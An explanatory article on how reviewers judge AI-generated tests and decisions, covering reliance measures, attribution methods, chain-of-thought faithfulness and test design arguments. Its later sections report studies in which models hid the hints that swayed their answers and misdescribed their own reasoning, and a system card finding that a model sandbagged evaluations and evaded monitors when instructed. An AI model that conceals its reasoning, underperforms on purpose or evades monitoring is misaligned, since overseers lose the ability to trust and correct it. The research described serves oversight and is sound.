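# Explanations and human oversight in AI-supported testing and decision-making

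## What a person is asked to judge when AI proposes a test or a decision

AI systems write software tests, suggest diagnoses, rate claims as true or false and propose actions for a computer to carry out. Often these outputs have no effect until a person, the reviewer, approves them. A process in which AI does some of the work and people decide at fixed points is a semi-automated pipeline. Reviewing is one form of human oversight, the ability and duty of people to understand, check, override or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk and measures its effectiveness by how much less likely and less severe it makes harm, so a reviewer's approval alone does not make oversight effective.

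Many systems attach an explanation to their output, such as a sentence, a score or a highlighted patch of an image. The explanation should show why the system produced the output or what supports it. The assumption that a reviewer will do better with an explanation than without one seems obvious but can mislead, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions.

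### From proposal to approval

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the program should have produced. The comparison is usually written as an assertion, a line of code that fails when a stated condition is false. For instance, `assert add(2, 3) == 5` fails if the function `add` returns anything but 5. The test oracle is whatever determines whether the program behaved correctly. Here it is the number 5, and somebody had to know that 5 was right. That is easy for addition but difficult for most real programs. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) describes determining the correct expected outcome as a major bottleneck in automated testing.

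An example from Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gives a fair idea of the reviewer's difficulty. A programmer needs a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and reports whether any two of the numbers lie closer together than the threshold. He asks a large language model (LLM), a system that writes text and code on request, for an assertion to check the function's answer. With the variables renamed, the proposal is:

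```
assert (not answer) or any(
    abs(a - b) < threshold
    for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

The assertion requires that whenever the function returns True, the list contains two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold. It has two faults, although it resembles the specification. It checks nothing when the function returns False, so a broken function that always returns False would pass. Its last condition also compares the values of the two numbers when it should compare their positions in the list. If a list contains 1.0 twice and the threshold is 0.5, the two entries are zero apart and the function should return True, but the assertion fails when it does.

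Suppose the LLM has also written a comment in English above the assertion. The programmer reads both, finds them sensible and approves them. The assertion then joins the test suite, the collection of tests that the team runs when the code changes, and becomes the oracle. If the assertion is wrong, a colleague may later change a correct function to satisfy it. The other fault is harder to notice because it never makes a test fail.

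Generated tests can also go wrong more systematically, because some generators take the expected result from what the code currently does. As *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out, this assumes that the code is correct. If the code contains a bug, the test records the bug as the expected behaviour. The test then passes and covers the faulty lines, so it scores well on the two measures researchers typically use to judge such generators. A reviewer who sees a new test pass therefore learns very little about whether the test is right. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of the field, notes that writing out a chain of reasoning before the assertion does not guarantee a correct oracle either.

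The reviewer has more to judge when the output comes from a test agent, software that sets, writes, selects or runs tests with some autonomy and reports the results. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, lists what an engineer may then accept without checking. Besides the expected result, the list includes the choice of test goal, the technique, the claim about what the test demonstrates and the evidence for that claim. Enoiu also asks whether engineers inspect an LLM's explanation of a test as a hypothesis or accept it as assurance. The list is conceptual and not based on case studies, but the faulty assertion above shows how easily engineers could come to accept an explanation as assurance.

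People review a suggested diagnosis in much the same way. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool analyses a head CT scan for acute haemorrhage, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist looks at the flagged image and either accepts the finding or overrides it and changes the report. A missed bleed delays treatment, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention. A senior colleague audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance over time.

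The radiologist can look for the bleeding directly on the scan, but the programmer must compare the assertion with the code's intended behavior. The only record of that intention may be one English sentence that leaves the handling of duplicates unspecified.

Both are humans in the loop, which means a person decides each case. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when needed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes this distinction precise with a causal test. If no output can take effect without the person's contribution, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the system proceeds by default and the person can only prevent or change the result, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives an example of each. A doctor who confirms a tumour that AI has detected in an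 X-ray is in the loop, while a bank analyst who can reverse the automatic blocking of a suspicious payment is on the loop.

Under Baum and Laux's definition, a person whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. The term therefore describes the person's position in the process, not how much thought they give to the case. This matters because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision has in effect become automated. The EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, given on the European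 Commission's *Article 14* page, also refers to automation bias. It requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard, override or reverse an output.

### Four outcomes and their measures

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer approves or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Good work takes effect | Good work is lost (underreliance) |
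| Output is wrong | An error takes effect (overreliance) | The reviewer catches the error |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, so it grows as the catch rate falls. Underreliance means rejecting correct outputs. It attracts less attention but can do as much damage. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and whose patient may die as a result. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

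Some researchers want a stricter definition of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half scored reliance as in the table above. Another ten also considered what the person had thought before seeing the advice. If a doctor already holds a wrong diagnosis and then accepts the same one from the AI, the doctor has made an error, but it is not clear that reliance on the AI caused it. The stricter measures exclude such cases, but they require researchers to collect an unaided decision first, as most of the 22 experiments did. A reviewer who receives an assertion already written has no earlier decision to compare it with, so the simpler table fits.

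In an invented example, an AI system produces 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong and 180 are right. The reviewer catches 10 of the wrong outputs, a catch rate of 50%, and rejects 18 of the right ones, a false rejection rate of 10%.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

Of the 172 outputs that take effect, 10 are wrong, or 5.8%, compared with 10% without review. This reviewer therefore removes a good part of the risk despite missing half the errors. But the reviewer also rejects 18 correct outputs, nearly two thirds of all rejections, and somebody must now redo them or do without. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the field. Losing 18 redundant software tests would be a nuisance, but a hospital could not accept losing 18 correct warnings of haemorrhage.

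The same figures show why accuracy, the share of cases in which the reviewer decides correctly, is a poor guide. The reviewer was right in 172 of 200 cases (162 good approvals and 10 catches), or 86%. Someone who approved all 200 without reading them would have been right in 180, or 90%. When most outputs are right, careful review can lower accuracy and still prevent harm. Yet accuracy is the most common measure in the literature. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer is judging well or just going along with it.

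### What the explanation is for

Explanations serve several purposes, of which finding errors matters most to the reviewer's decision. The person who approves an output also takes responsibility for it and may have to justify it later. A person affected by the decision may want to contest it, and those who run the system want to learn how it fails. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a framework of what different people need from machine-learning models, lists these as separate needs. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives the purposes of explanation from legal requirements, likewise separates contesting a decision from checking an individual result.

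Each purpose may need a different explanation. To find the fault in the assertion about close numbers, the programmer needs something to check. The list with 1.0 in it twice, shown next to the expected answer, would probably help more than a fluent paragraph about the test's aim. To answer for the approval a year later, the same programmer needs a record of what the test was supposed to establish and the evidence for it at the time. The people who maintain the generator learn little from one assertion and need to see a pattern across many, such as a tendency to confuse values with positions. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* makes a similar distinction between local explanations, which concern a single output and help people control it, and global ones, which concern the whole system and help people know its limits.

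People rarely need to contest a software test, but they may need to contest a decision made about them. EDPS holds that the person affected should receive enough information to understand, review and challenge the decision. A coloured patch on a CT scan may give the radiologist the explanation they need without helping the patient do any of this.

Explanations can also serve a purpose that conflicts with finding errors. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists increasing acceptance of an AI system, and making its adoption more likely, as the first purpose of explanations. That is legitimate if the system deserves acceptance. But an explanation that makes reviewers more willing to approve outputs may also make them more willing to approve incorrect ones, unless it helps them tell the difference.

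Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that models how people pick out a signal from noise, allows a precise version of the question. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system in its terms, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to separate two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to distinguish signal from noise. The criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence a person demands before acting. If the signal is a wrong output and the action is rejection, then in the standard model

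d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

where z converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 10% is about −1.28). A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means that the reviewer needs stronger evidence of a fault before rejecting anything.

Now give the reviewer of the 200 outputs one of two explanations, again with invented results.

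| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 20 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 180 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Wrong share of approved outputs | 5.8% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.26 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.22 |

Both explanations raise accuracy by the same three points. With explanation A, d′ barely changes, so the reviewer is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The reviewer is just readier to approve, and so approves nine more right outputs and three more wrong ones. With explanation B, the reviewer tells right from wrong better, and the number of errors that take effect falls from ten to four. An organisation could not choose between the two on accuracy alone, and would choose A if it judged by how smoothly approvals went.

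An experiment can tell A from B only if it includes wrong outputs and the researchers know which ones they are and report the catch rate and the false rejection rate separately. Asking reviewers how much they trust the system can't replace this because, as Raees and Papangelis observe, people can report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

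## How explanations are produced and whether they give the real reason

A defect predictor is a model that estimates how likely a file of source code is to contain a bug. Suppose one gives a file a score of 0.60, and a reviewer must decide whether to hold the file back. The predictor's makers could explain the score in any of five common ways, each of which answers a different question.

| Kind | What the reviewer might see | Question it answers |
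|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Recent changes contributed 0.35 to the score, the number of authors 0.15 | Which inputs raised the score, and by how much? |
| Counterfactual | With a typical amount of recent change, the score would have been 0.20 | What would have had to be different? |
| Stated confidence | Confidence in this warning: 60% | How likely is the warning to be right? |
| Written rationale | "Several people rewrote this file in a hurry, so mistakes are likely" | What is the argument for the warning? |
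| Cited evidence | Links to three recent changes to the same function | Where can I check? |

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to do this for text. One deletes or masks a word and records how much the output changes. Another calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes when each input changes slightly. A third, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one on inputs similar to a single case. The same calculations can highlight a patch on a CT scan, using pixels instead of words.

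Changing one input at a time gives an ambiguous result when the inputs work together. The defect predictor has two inputs, code churn (how much of the file changed recently) and the number of authors. A developer can measure their effects by running the predictor with the file's real values for one input, both or neither, and typical values for the rest.

| Real values supplied | Score |
|---|---|
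| Neither | 0.10 |
| Code churn only | 0.40 |
| Number of authors only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Churn adds 0.30 to the score if the number of authors is typical, but 0.40 if the predictor has the real number. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the members of a coalition, settle the matter by averaging over every order in which the inputs could arrive. The value for input i is

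φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The number of inputs is n, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their real values. With two inputs, the fraction in front is always ½, so

φ(churn) = ½ (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.35

φ(authors) = ½ (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.15

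The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between the file's score and the score for a typical file. Each extra input doubles the number of sets, so for models with many inputs, programs such as SHAP, the best-known implementation, estimate the values from samples.

A reviewer who reads "churn 0.35" will probably conclude that the score would have been much lower with less churn, which is correct for this predictor. A second, invented predictor gives 0.10 with neither input, 0.80 with churn only, 0.60 with authors only and 0.60 with both. Its Shapley values are also 0.35 for churn and 0.15 for authors, but removing churn when both inputs are present leaves its score at 0.60.

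| Change to the file | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical churn, real number of authors | Score falls from 0.60 to 0.20 | Score stays at 0.60 |
| Real churn, typical number of authors | Score falls from 0.60 to 0.40 | Score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 |

The attributions are identical, yet the two predictors respond differently to the same changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, as they did above. It is linear if, for any model that just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

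Imagine a user who wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one input increases slightly, and who decides by looking only at the attribution. Whatever rule the user adopts,

lowest detection rate ≤ highest false alarm rate

The detection rate is the probability that the user reports a rise when the output rises, for the least favourable model that behaves this way. The false alarm rate is the probability that the user reports a rise when the output falls, again for the least favourable model. A user who relies on the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than one who tosses a coin. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the case being explained, then adjusts their behaviour far from it until their attributions match. This is possible because the attribution depends on the baseline data as well as the case.

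The theorem assumes continuous inputs, some baseline data away from the case, and a family of models flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces. It applies to ordinary neural networks but not to purely linear models. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. These were small networks, so the results don't establish how attributions perform on a modern radiology system, but they do mean that anyone who offers an attribution should have to show that it is reliable.

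Attribution to individual inputs can also fail when inputs are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that this can happen even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attribution to whole groups can avoid the failure. Churn and the number of authors may well rise together, in which case a single figure for both would be safer than separate figures of 0.35 and 0.15.

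### Counterfactuals and stated confidence

A program produces a counterfactual by changing an input, running the model again and recording the new output. It usually searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Here, counterfactuals show a difference between the two predictors that Shapley values do not. If the team holds back any file that scores 0.50 or more, the first predictor would release this file after either input was changed to a typical value, but the second would release it only after both were changed.

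Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated queries when the user has a specific question about the model's behaviour. One of their examples is a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, which a disease model should ignore. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs examined.

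A counterfactual found this way is accurate about the model because someone has run the model on the changed input. But it may have no bearing on whether the file has a bug. For example, removing an author's name from the records would lower the predictor's score without fixing anything in the code. Many different changes would usually reverse a decision, and the tool's maker chooses which to show.

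Stated confidence helps the reviewer decide how closely to check an output, which is a more modest purpose than explaining it. For an LLM, a developer can calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, ask the model for a number, or generate several answers and count how many agree. Confidence is calibrated if the figures match the results over many cases, so that about 80% of the outputs marked "80%" are right.

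Calibration alone doesn't help reviewers find errors. In the earlier example, 180 of 200 outputs were right. Labeling every output "90%" would be perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer still wouldn't know which 20 to reject. Confidence helps the reviewer choose only if it is lower for wrong outputs than for right ones, and even then a number alone gives the reviewer nothing to check. Sun and colleagues tried to give reviewers something to check in automated fact-checking. Their method finds passages that agree or conflict with each other and guides the model to explain its uncertainty by referring to them.

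### Written rationales and cited evidence

The order in which a model produces its answer and its rationale limits what the rationale can report. Some systems answer first. In Sun's notation, with x for the input, ŷ for the answer and z for the rationale,

ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". The model draws an answer from the probabilities that the input makes likely, and then draws a rationale that suits both. If an LLM wrote the assertion about close numbers first and the English comment afterwards, the comment can't have influenced the assertion. Other systems reverse the order:

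z ~ p(z | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, z)

Chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that an LLM writes before its final answer, follows this second pattern. The steps can therefore affect the answer, but coming first doesn't prove that they did, because the model can still use the input x directly.

Citations are similarly ambiguous, because they look the same whether the system retrieved documents and passed them to the model before it answered, or answered first and then looked for documents that agreed. Researchers can test whether the model depended on a passage by removing it, which should weaken the answer (comprehensiveness), or by removing everything else, which should leave the answer intact (sufficiency). Sun warns that such deletions may change the answer only because they make the input unnatural. Sun also found that highlighted words could score well on faithfulness and still be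 a poor guide to whether a model had used the documents supplied to it.

A reviewer may not need to know whether the model used the passage, because if it supports the claim, it does so either way.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The rationale in the opening table, "Several people rewrote this file in a hurry", is plausible, meaning that it convinces its reader. But it isn't fully faithful, because it doesn't report what actually produced the score. The predictor has only two numbers and no information about hurry, so that detail is embellishment. Sun adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve what they set out to do, and evaluates all three separately. In Sun's comparison of highlighting methods, those that agreed better with the passages human annotators had marked tended to score lower on comprehensiveness, one of the tests of faithfulness.

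Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought.

- Causal relevance: each step matters. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was idle.
- Causal dependence: the answer really follows from the written steps and doesn't come from some other source.
- Completeness: the steps include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
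- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

The last condition fits poorly with the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede. An accurate record of a model's bad reasoning would be faithful but unsound, yet it might also be the most useful explanation for a reviewer. A comment that read "this compares values and ignores positions" would have immediately exposed the fault in the assertion about close numbers.

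Studies of what happens inside models show how much a fluent explanation can differ from the computation behind an answer. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation resembled looking up a rough answer in a table. When asked how it had obtained the sum, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In other cases, a chain of thought gave the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. Barez and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to LLMs running many calculations in parallel. Several of these may lead to the same answer, and a sequence of sentences can report only some of them.

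Researchers often overlook the gap between a model's stated reasoning and how it actually reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used an LLM to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a checklist in 2021 that many organisations use. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* are:

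- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended users can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

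Explanation accuracy corresponds to faithfulness, and NIST distinguishes it from the accuracy of the decision. A system can give a wrong diagnosis and accurately explain how it reached it. The Meaningful principle is close to plausibility but requires people to understand the explanation, and people can be convinced by things they don't understand. The rationale about hurry would satisfy the first two principles and fail the third. The checklist gives no method for measuring explanation accuracy, which has turned out to be the difficult part for LLMs.

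### Planting a hint in the question

Nobody can look up the true reason for an LLM's answer, so researchers plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives a clear account of the procedure. The researcher puts a multiple-choice question to the model and records its answer. The researcher then repeats the question with a hint that favours a wrong option, for example a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the answer switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint:

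faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Barez and colleagues report that Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

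Those models wrote out their steps only when prompted. By 2025 companies were training reasoning models to produce long chains of thought before answering, which gave some hope that the text would be more faithful. Anthropic tested two of these models with six types of hint. Barez and colleagues and Young both report that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young adds that when training in the same study rewarded models for exploiting a hint, they learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

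Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate hardly depended on model size but varied widely with the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

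These percentages depend on the hints and the judge used, so no single figure for the faithfulness of AI reasoning means much without those details. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons for the higher score: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. For hints that cite a professor, Young's main judge, an LLM that assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint, gave a rate of 53.9%. A second procedure, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said", gave 97.3%. The two can differ because a model can mention the professor and still present its answer as the result of independent thought.

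Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. Young's most important result for reviewers is that the hint is mentioned far more often in the working text than in the answer. In a rough keyword count, it appeared in the working text in about 87.5% of cases and in the answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, a public model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which examines the same gap, found almost no cases where the answer mentioned an influence that the working text omitted. A reviewer who reads only the final answer may therefore miss a warning in the working text.

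Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts omissions as misreporting. Any short account of a large calculation has to omit a lot. When they ran the test on three small models, it classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful, in line with earlier work. They then applied other tests to the same explanations. In one, they replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, which indicates that the text had affected the answer in those cases. In another, they made the model unlearn single reasoning steps. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations that this test could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

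Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each explanation many times. With the professor hint, one model's chance of mentioning the hint in at least one explanation rose to about 90% after 16 attempts. This suggests that the model could report the hint but often happened not to. More attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata, so incompleteness doesn't explain all the omissions.

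The objection is a good argument against the claim that chains of thought are mere decoration, but it is less reassuring for a reviewer, who normally sees one explanation, not sixteen. If that explanation omits the factor that decided the case, the reviewer is no better off if researchers call it incomplete rather than unfaithful. Sun's experiments are a reason to be cautious about all such tests, because training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness didn't reliably improve its results on others. The measures probably capture different things.

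A chain of thought may still be good enough for monitoring, where a person or another program reads it for signs of misconduct. The text must reveal misconduct but need not report every cause of an answer. Researchers call this property monitorability, and until recently developers of advanced models could see it as a reason for optimism. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that monitorability had decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* calls the decrease "substantial". Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the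 monitors during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI notes that most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to hide. It found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary text, and reports that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Some outside experts worry more that Astra's architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, will encourage competitors to build models whose reasoning people can't read at all (Fortune, 2026).

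### A score for explanations in AI testing tools

Developers of testing tools would like to reduce all this to a number. *The Role of Explainable AI in Automated Software Testing* (2025), a review that has not itself gone through peer review, notes that the field has no widely accepted measure of explanation quality. Bajaj and Khetan (2026), in *Governance Controls for AI-Generated Test Artifacts in Autonomous Software Testing*, propose an explainability score:

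ES = 1 − H(Y | X, E) / H(Y | X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, and H(Y | X, E) is what remains once E is known too. The score is therefore the fraction of H(Y | X) that E removes. Bajaj and Khetan don't define Y, X and E, but they say the score concerns uncertainty in AI testing decisions, so presumably Y is the decision, X the input and E the explanation. The score's meaning then depends on how one understands Y and whose uncertainty one counts.

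If ES is calculated from the reviewer's own uncertainty about whether a generated test is right, it measures how persuasive the explanation is. A reviewer who thinks the test is equally likely to be right or wrong has 1 bit of uncertainty. If a fluent but false rationale then makes the reviewer 99% sure that the test is right, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits and the explanation scores 0.92. An equally convincing true rationale would get the same score.

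If Y is the AI system's decision to accept or reject the test, an explanation can score 1 by repeating the decision without giving a reason. But if the system always makes the same decision for the same input, X determines Y, so H(Y | X) is zero and the formula is undefined.

The score is most useful when Y is whether the test is actually right and researchers estimate the entropies from tests they have checked. A rationale that praises every test in the same words then scores 0, however convincing it is. But explanations can score high without being true. Explanations that praised every wrong test and criticised every right one would score 1, because anyone who knew the pattern could work out which tests were right, yet a reviewer who took them at face value would be wrong every time. None of these versions of the score measures faithfulness, which is whether the explanation gives the real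 reason for the output.

Bajaj and Khetan report an ES of 90.8% for their own framework, compared with 55.3% for AI testing without its controls and 43.1% for traditional testing. These figures are hard to interpret because the results list "uncertainty reduction" separately, at 88.1%, although the formula defines ES as the reduction in uncertainty. The study involved no human reviewers and did not test whether the explanations were faithful. The explanations came from SHAP and from attention scores, which record how heavily a model weights each part of its input, so the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP apply to some of them. The framework also aims to maximise ES, along with other quantities. If ES measures the reduction in the reviewer's uncertainty, this would favour convincing explanations whether or not they are true. The catch rate and the false rejection rate would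 be far more useful to a testing team.

### Using a rationale that may be unfaithful

A reviewer might reply that the real reason doesn't matter, since mathematicians check a proof without asking how its author thought of it. If an LLM claims in its rationale that the assertion about close numbers wrongly fails for a list that contains 1.0 twice, the programmer can run that case in a few seconds. If the assertion fails, it is faulty, whatever calculations led the LLM to suggest the list. Barez and colleagues accept a limited version of this argument. They consider a chain of thought useful, subject to validation, when it omits a shortcut the model took. They call it partially useful when the model silently corrected an error, because the answer is right even though the described reasoning is not. They consider it actively misleading when a hint or bias decided the answer and the text gives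 a different reason.

The argument holds only for what the reviewer can check. A programmer can run a test case, but the shop has to decide whether to refund a customer after 30 days or 31, however confidently an LLM states an answer. The evidence must also be independent of the output, so a passing run doesn't count if the tool took the expected value from the code under test.

Even true and independent evidence can mislead by omission. A rationale for the assertion about close numbers could cite five cases in which the function correctly returns True, and the programmer could verify each one without noticing that the assertion accepts False whether or not it is correct. A model influenced by a hint produces similarly one-sided evidence, because it looks for support for an answer it already has. Besides checking the cited evidence, the reviewer therefore has to look for cases the rationale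 omits, which takes up much of the time the rationale was supposed to save.

Sometimes a reviewer needs to know the real reason for a decision. A bank officer who must make sure that a loan model doesn't penalise applicants for their ethnicity needs more than accurate facts about an applicant's income. Those facts may even justify the refusal, although ethnicity still tipped the decision. Anyone who has to repair the system also needs the real reason. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, then writes "no obstacles ahead" in its reasoning. Engineers who trust that sentence will look for a failure to detect the cyclist and leave the actual fault, which is in the classification, unfixed.

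## How a generated test can be explained to its reviewer

A generated test can run and pass while nobody on the team knows why it exists or what it shows. *VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. A developer asks an AI coding tool to test a new login component before colleagues review the code. The tests compile, pass and cover most of the code, but most check only that a function returned something. None tries a wrong password or an expired session, so they would all still pass if a later change let the wrong people in.

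Tabassum and colleagues generated tests for 15 student projects with three AI coding tools and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that all three tools used. The tests usually ran, and weak assertions and missing edge cases were more common than errors that stopped them from running. This result is tentative because AI agents did the scoring. One tool, Kiro, wrote 382 test cases in 21 files for a single project. The instructions asked for source code only, with "No explanations or additional text", so a reviewer would have had to work out the purpose of each test from its code.

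Developers usually explain a test through names and comments. Search-based generators, which try many inputs and keep those that reach new parts of the code, produce tests without meaningful names. Biagiola, Ghislotti and Tonella (2024), in *Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models*, used LLMs to rename the tests and their variables without changing what the tests covered. Ten professional developers found the renamed tests as readable as developer-written ones. Comments could state a test's purpose, but *Assertion-Aware Test Code Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they are often missing, outdated or inconsistent, especially in generated tests.

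Even a good test name leaves out much of what a reviewer needs. For example, `session_expires_after_30_minutes` is easy to read, but it doesn't show who chose the 30-minute limit or why the team needs this test when it already has four others on sessions.

### The parts of a test design argument

Enoiu and Feldt (2026), in *Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation*, propose attaching a short justification to each test, which they call a test design argument. They borrow the idea from a well-known guide to research writing, in which a writer supports a claim with reasons and the reasons with evidence. Their template has four fields:

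- Test goal: the broader objective that the test serves, such as showing that the software meets a requirement.
- Claim: what this particular test should demonstrate.
- Reason: why the team needs the test in this context.
- Evidence: material that a reviewer can inspect to judge whether the reason supports the claim.

A closing sentence joins the four into one argument. Either an engineer or an AI assistant can fill in the template.

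The goal and the claim are separate because several tests can serve one goal in different ways. If the goal is to show that login meets its requirements, one test's claim might be that a wrong password is rejected, and another's that a session expires on time. Enoiu and Feldt list several types of claim: a test may show that the software satisfies a requirement, reveal a fault, add coverage, reduce a risk, confirm that a change has left old behaviour intact, or give confidence in everyday operation. Knowing the type helps a reviewer avoid reading too much into a pass. For example, if the claim is only that a test covers more lines, a pass is not evidence that those lines are correct.

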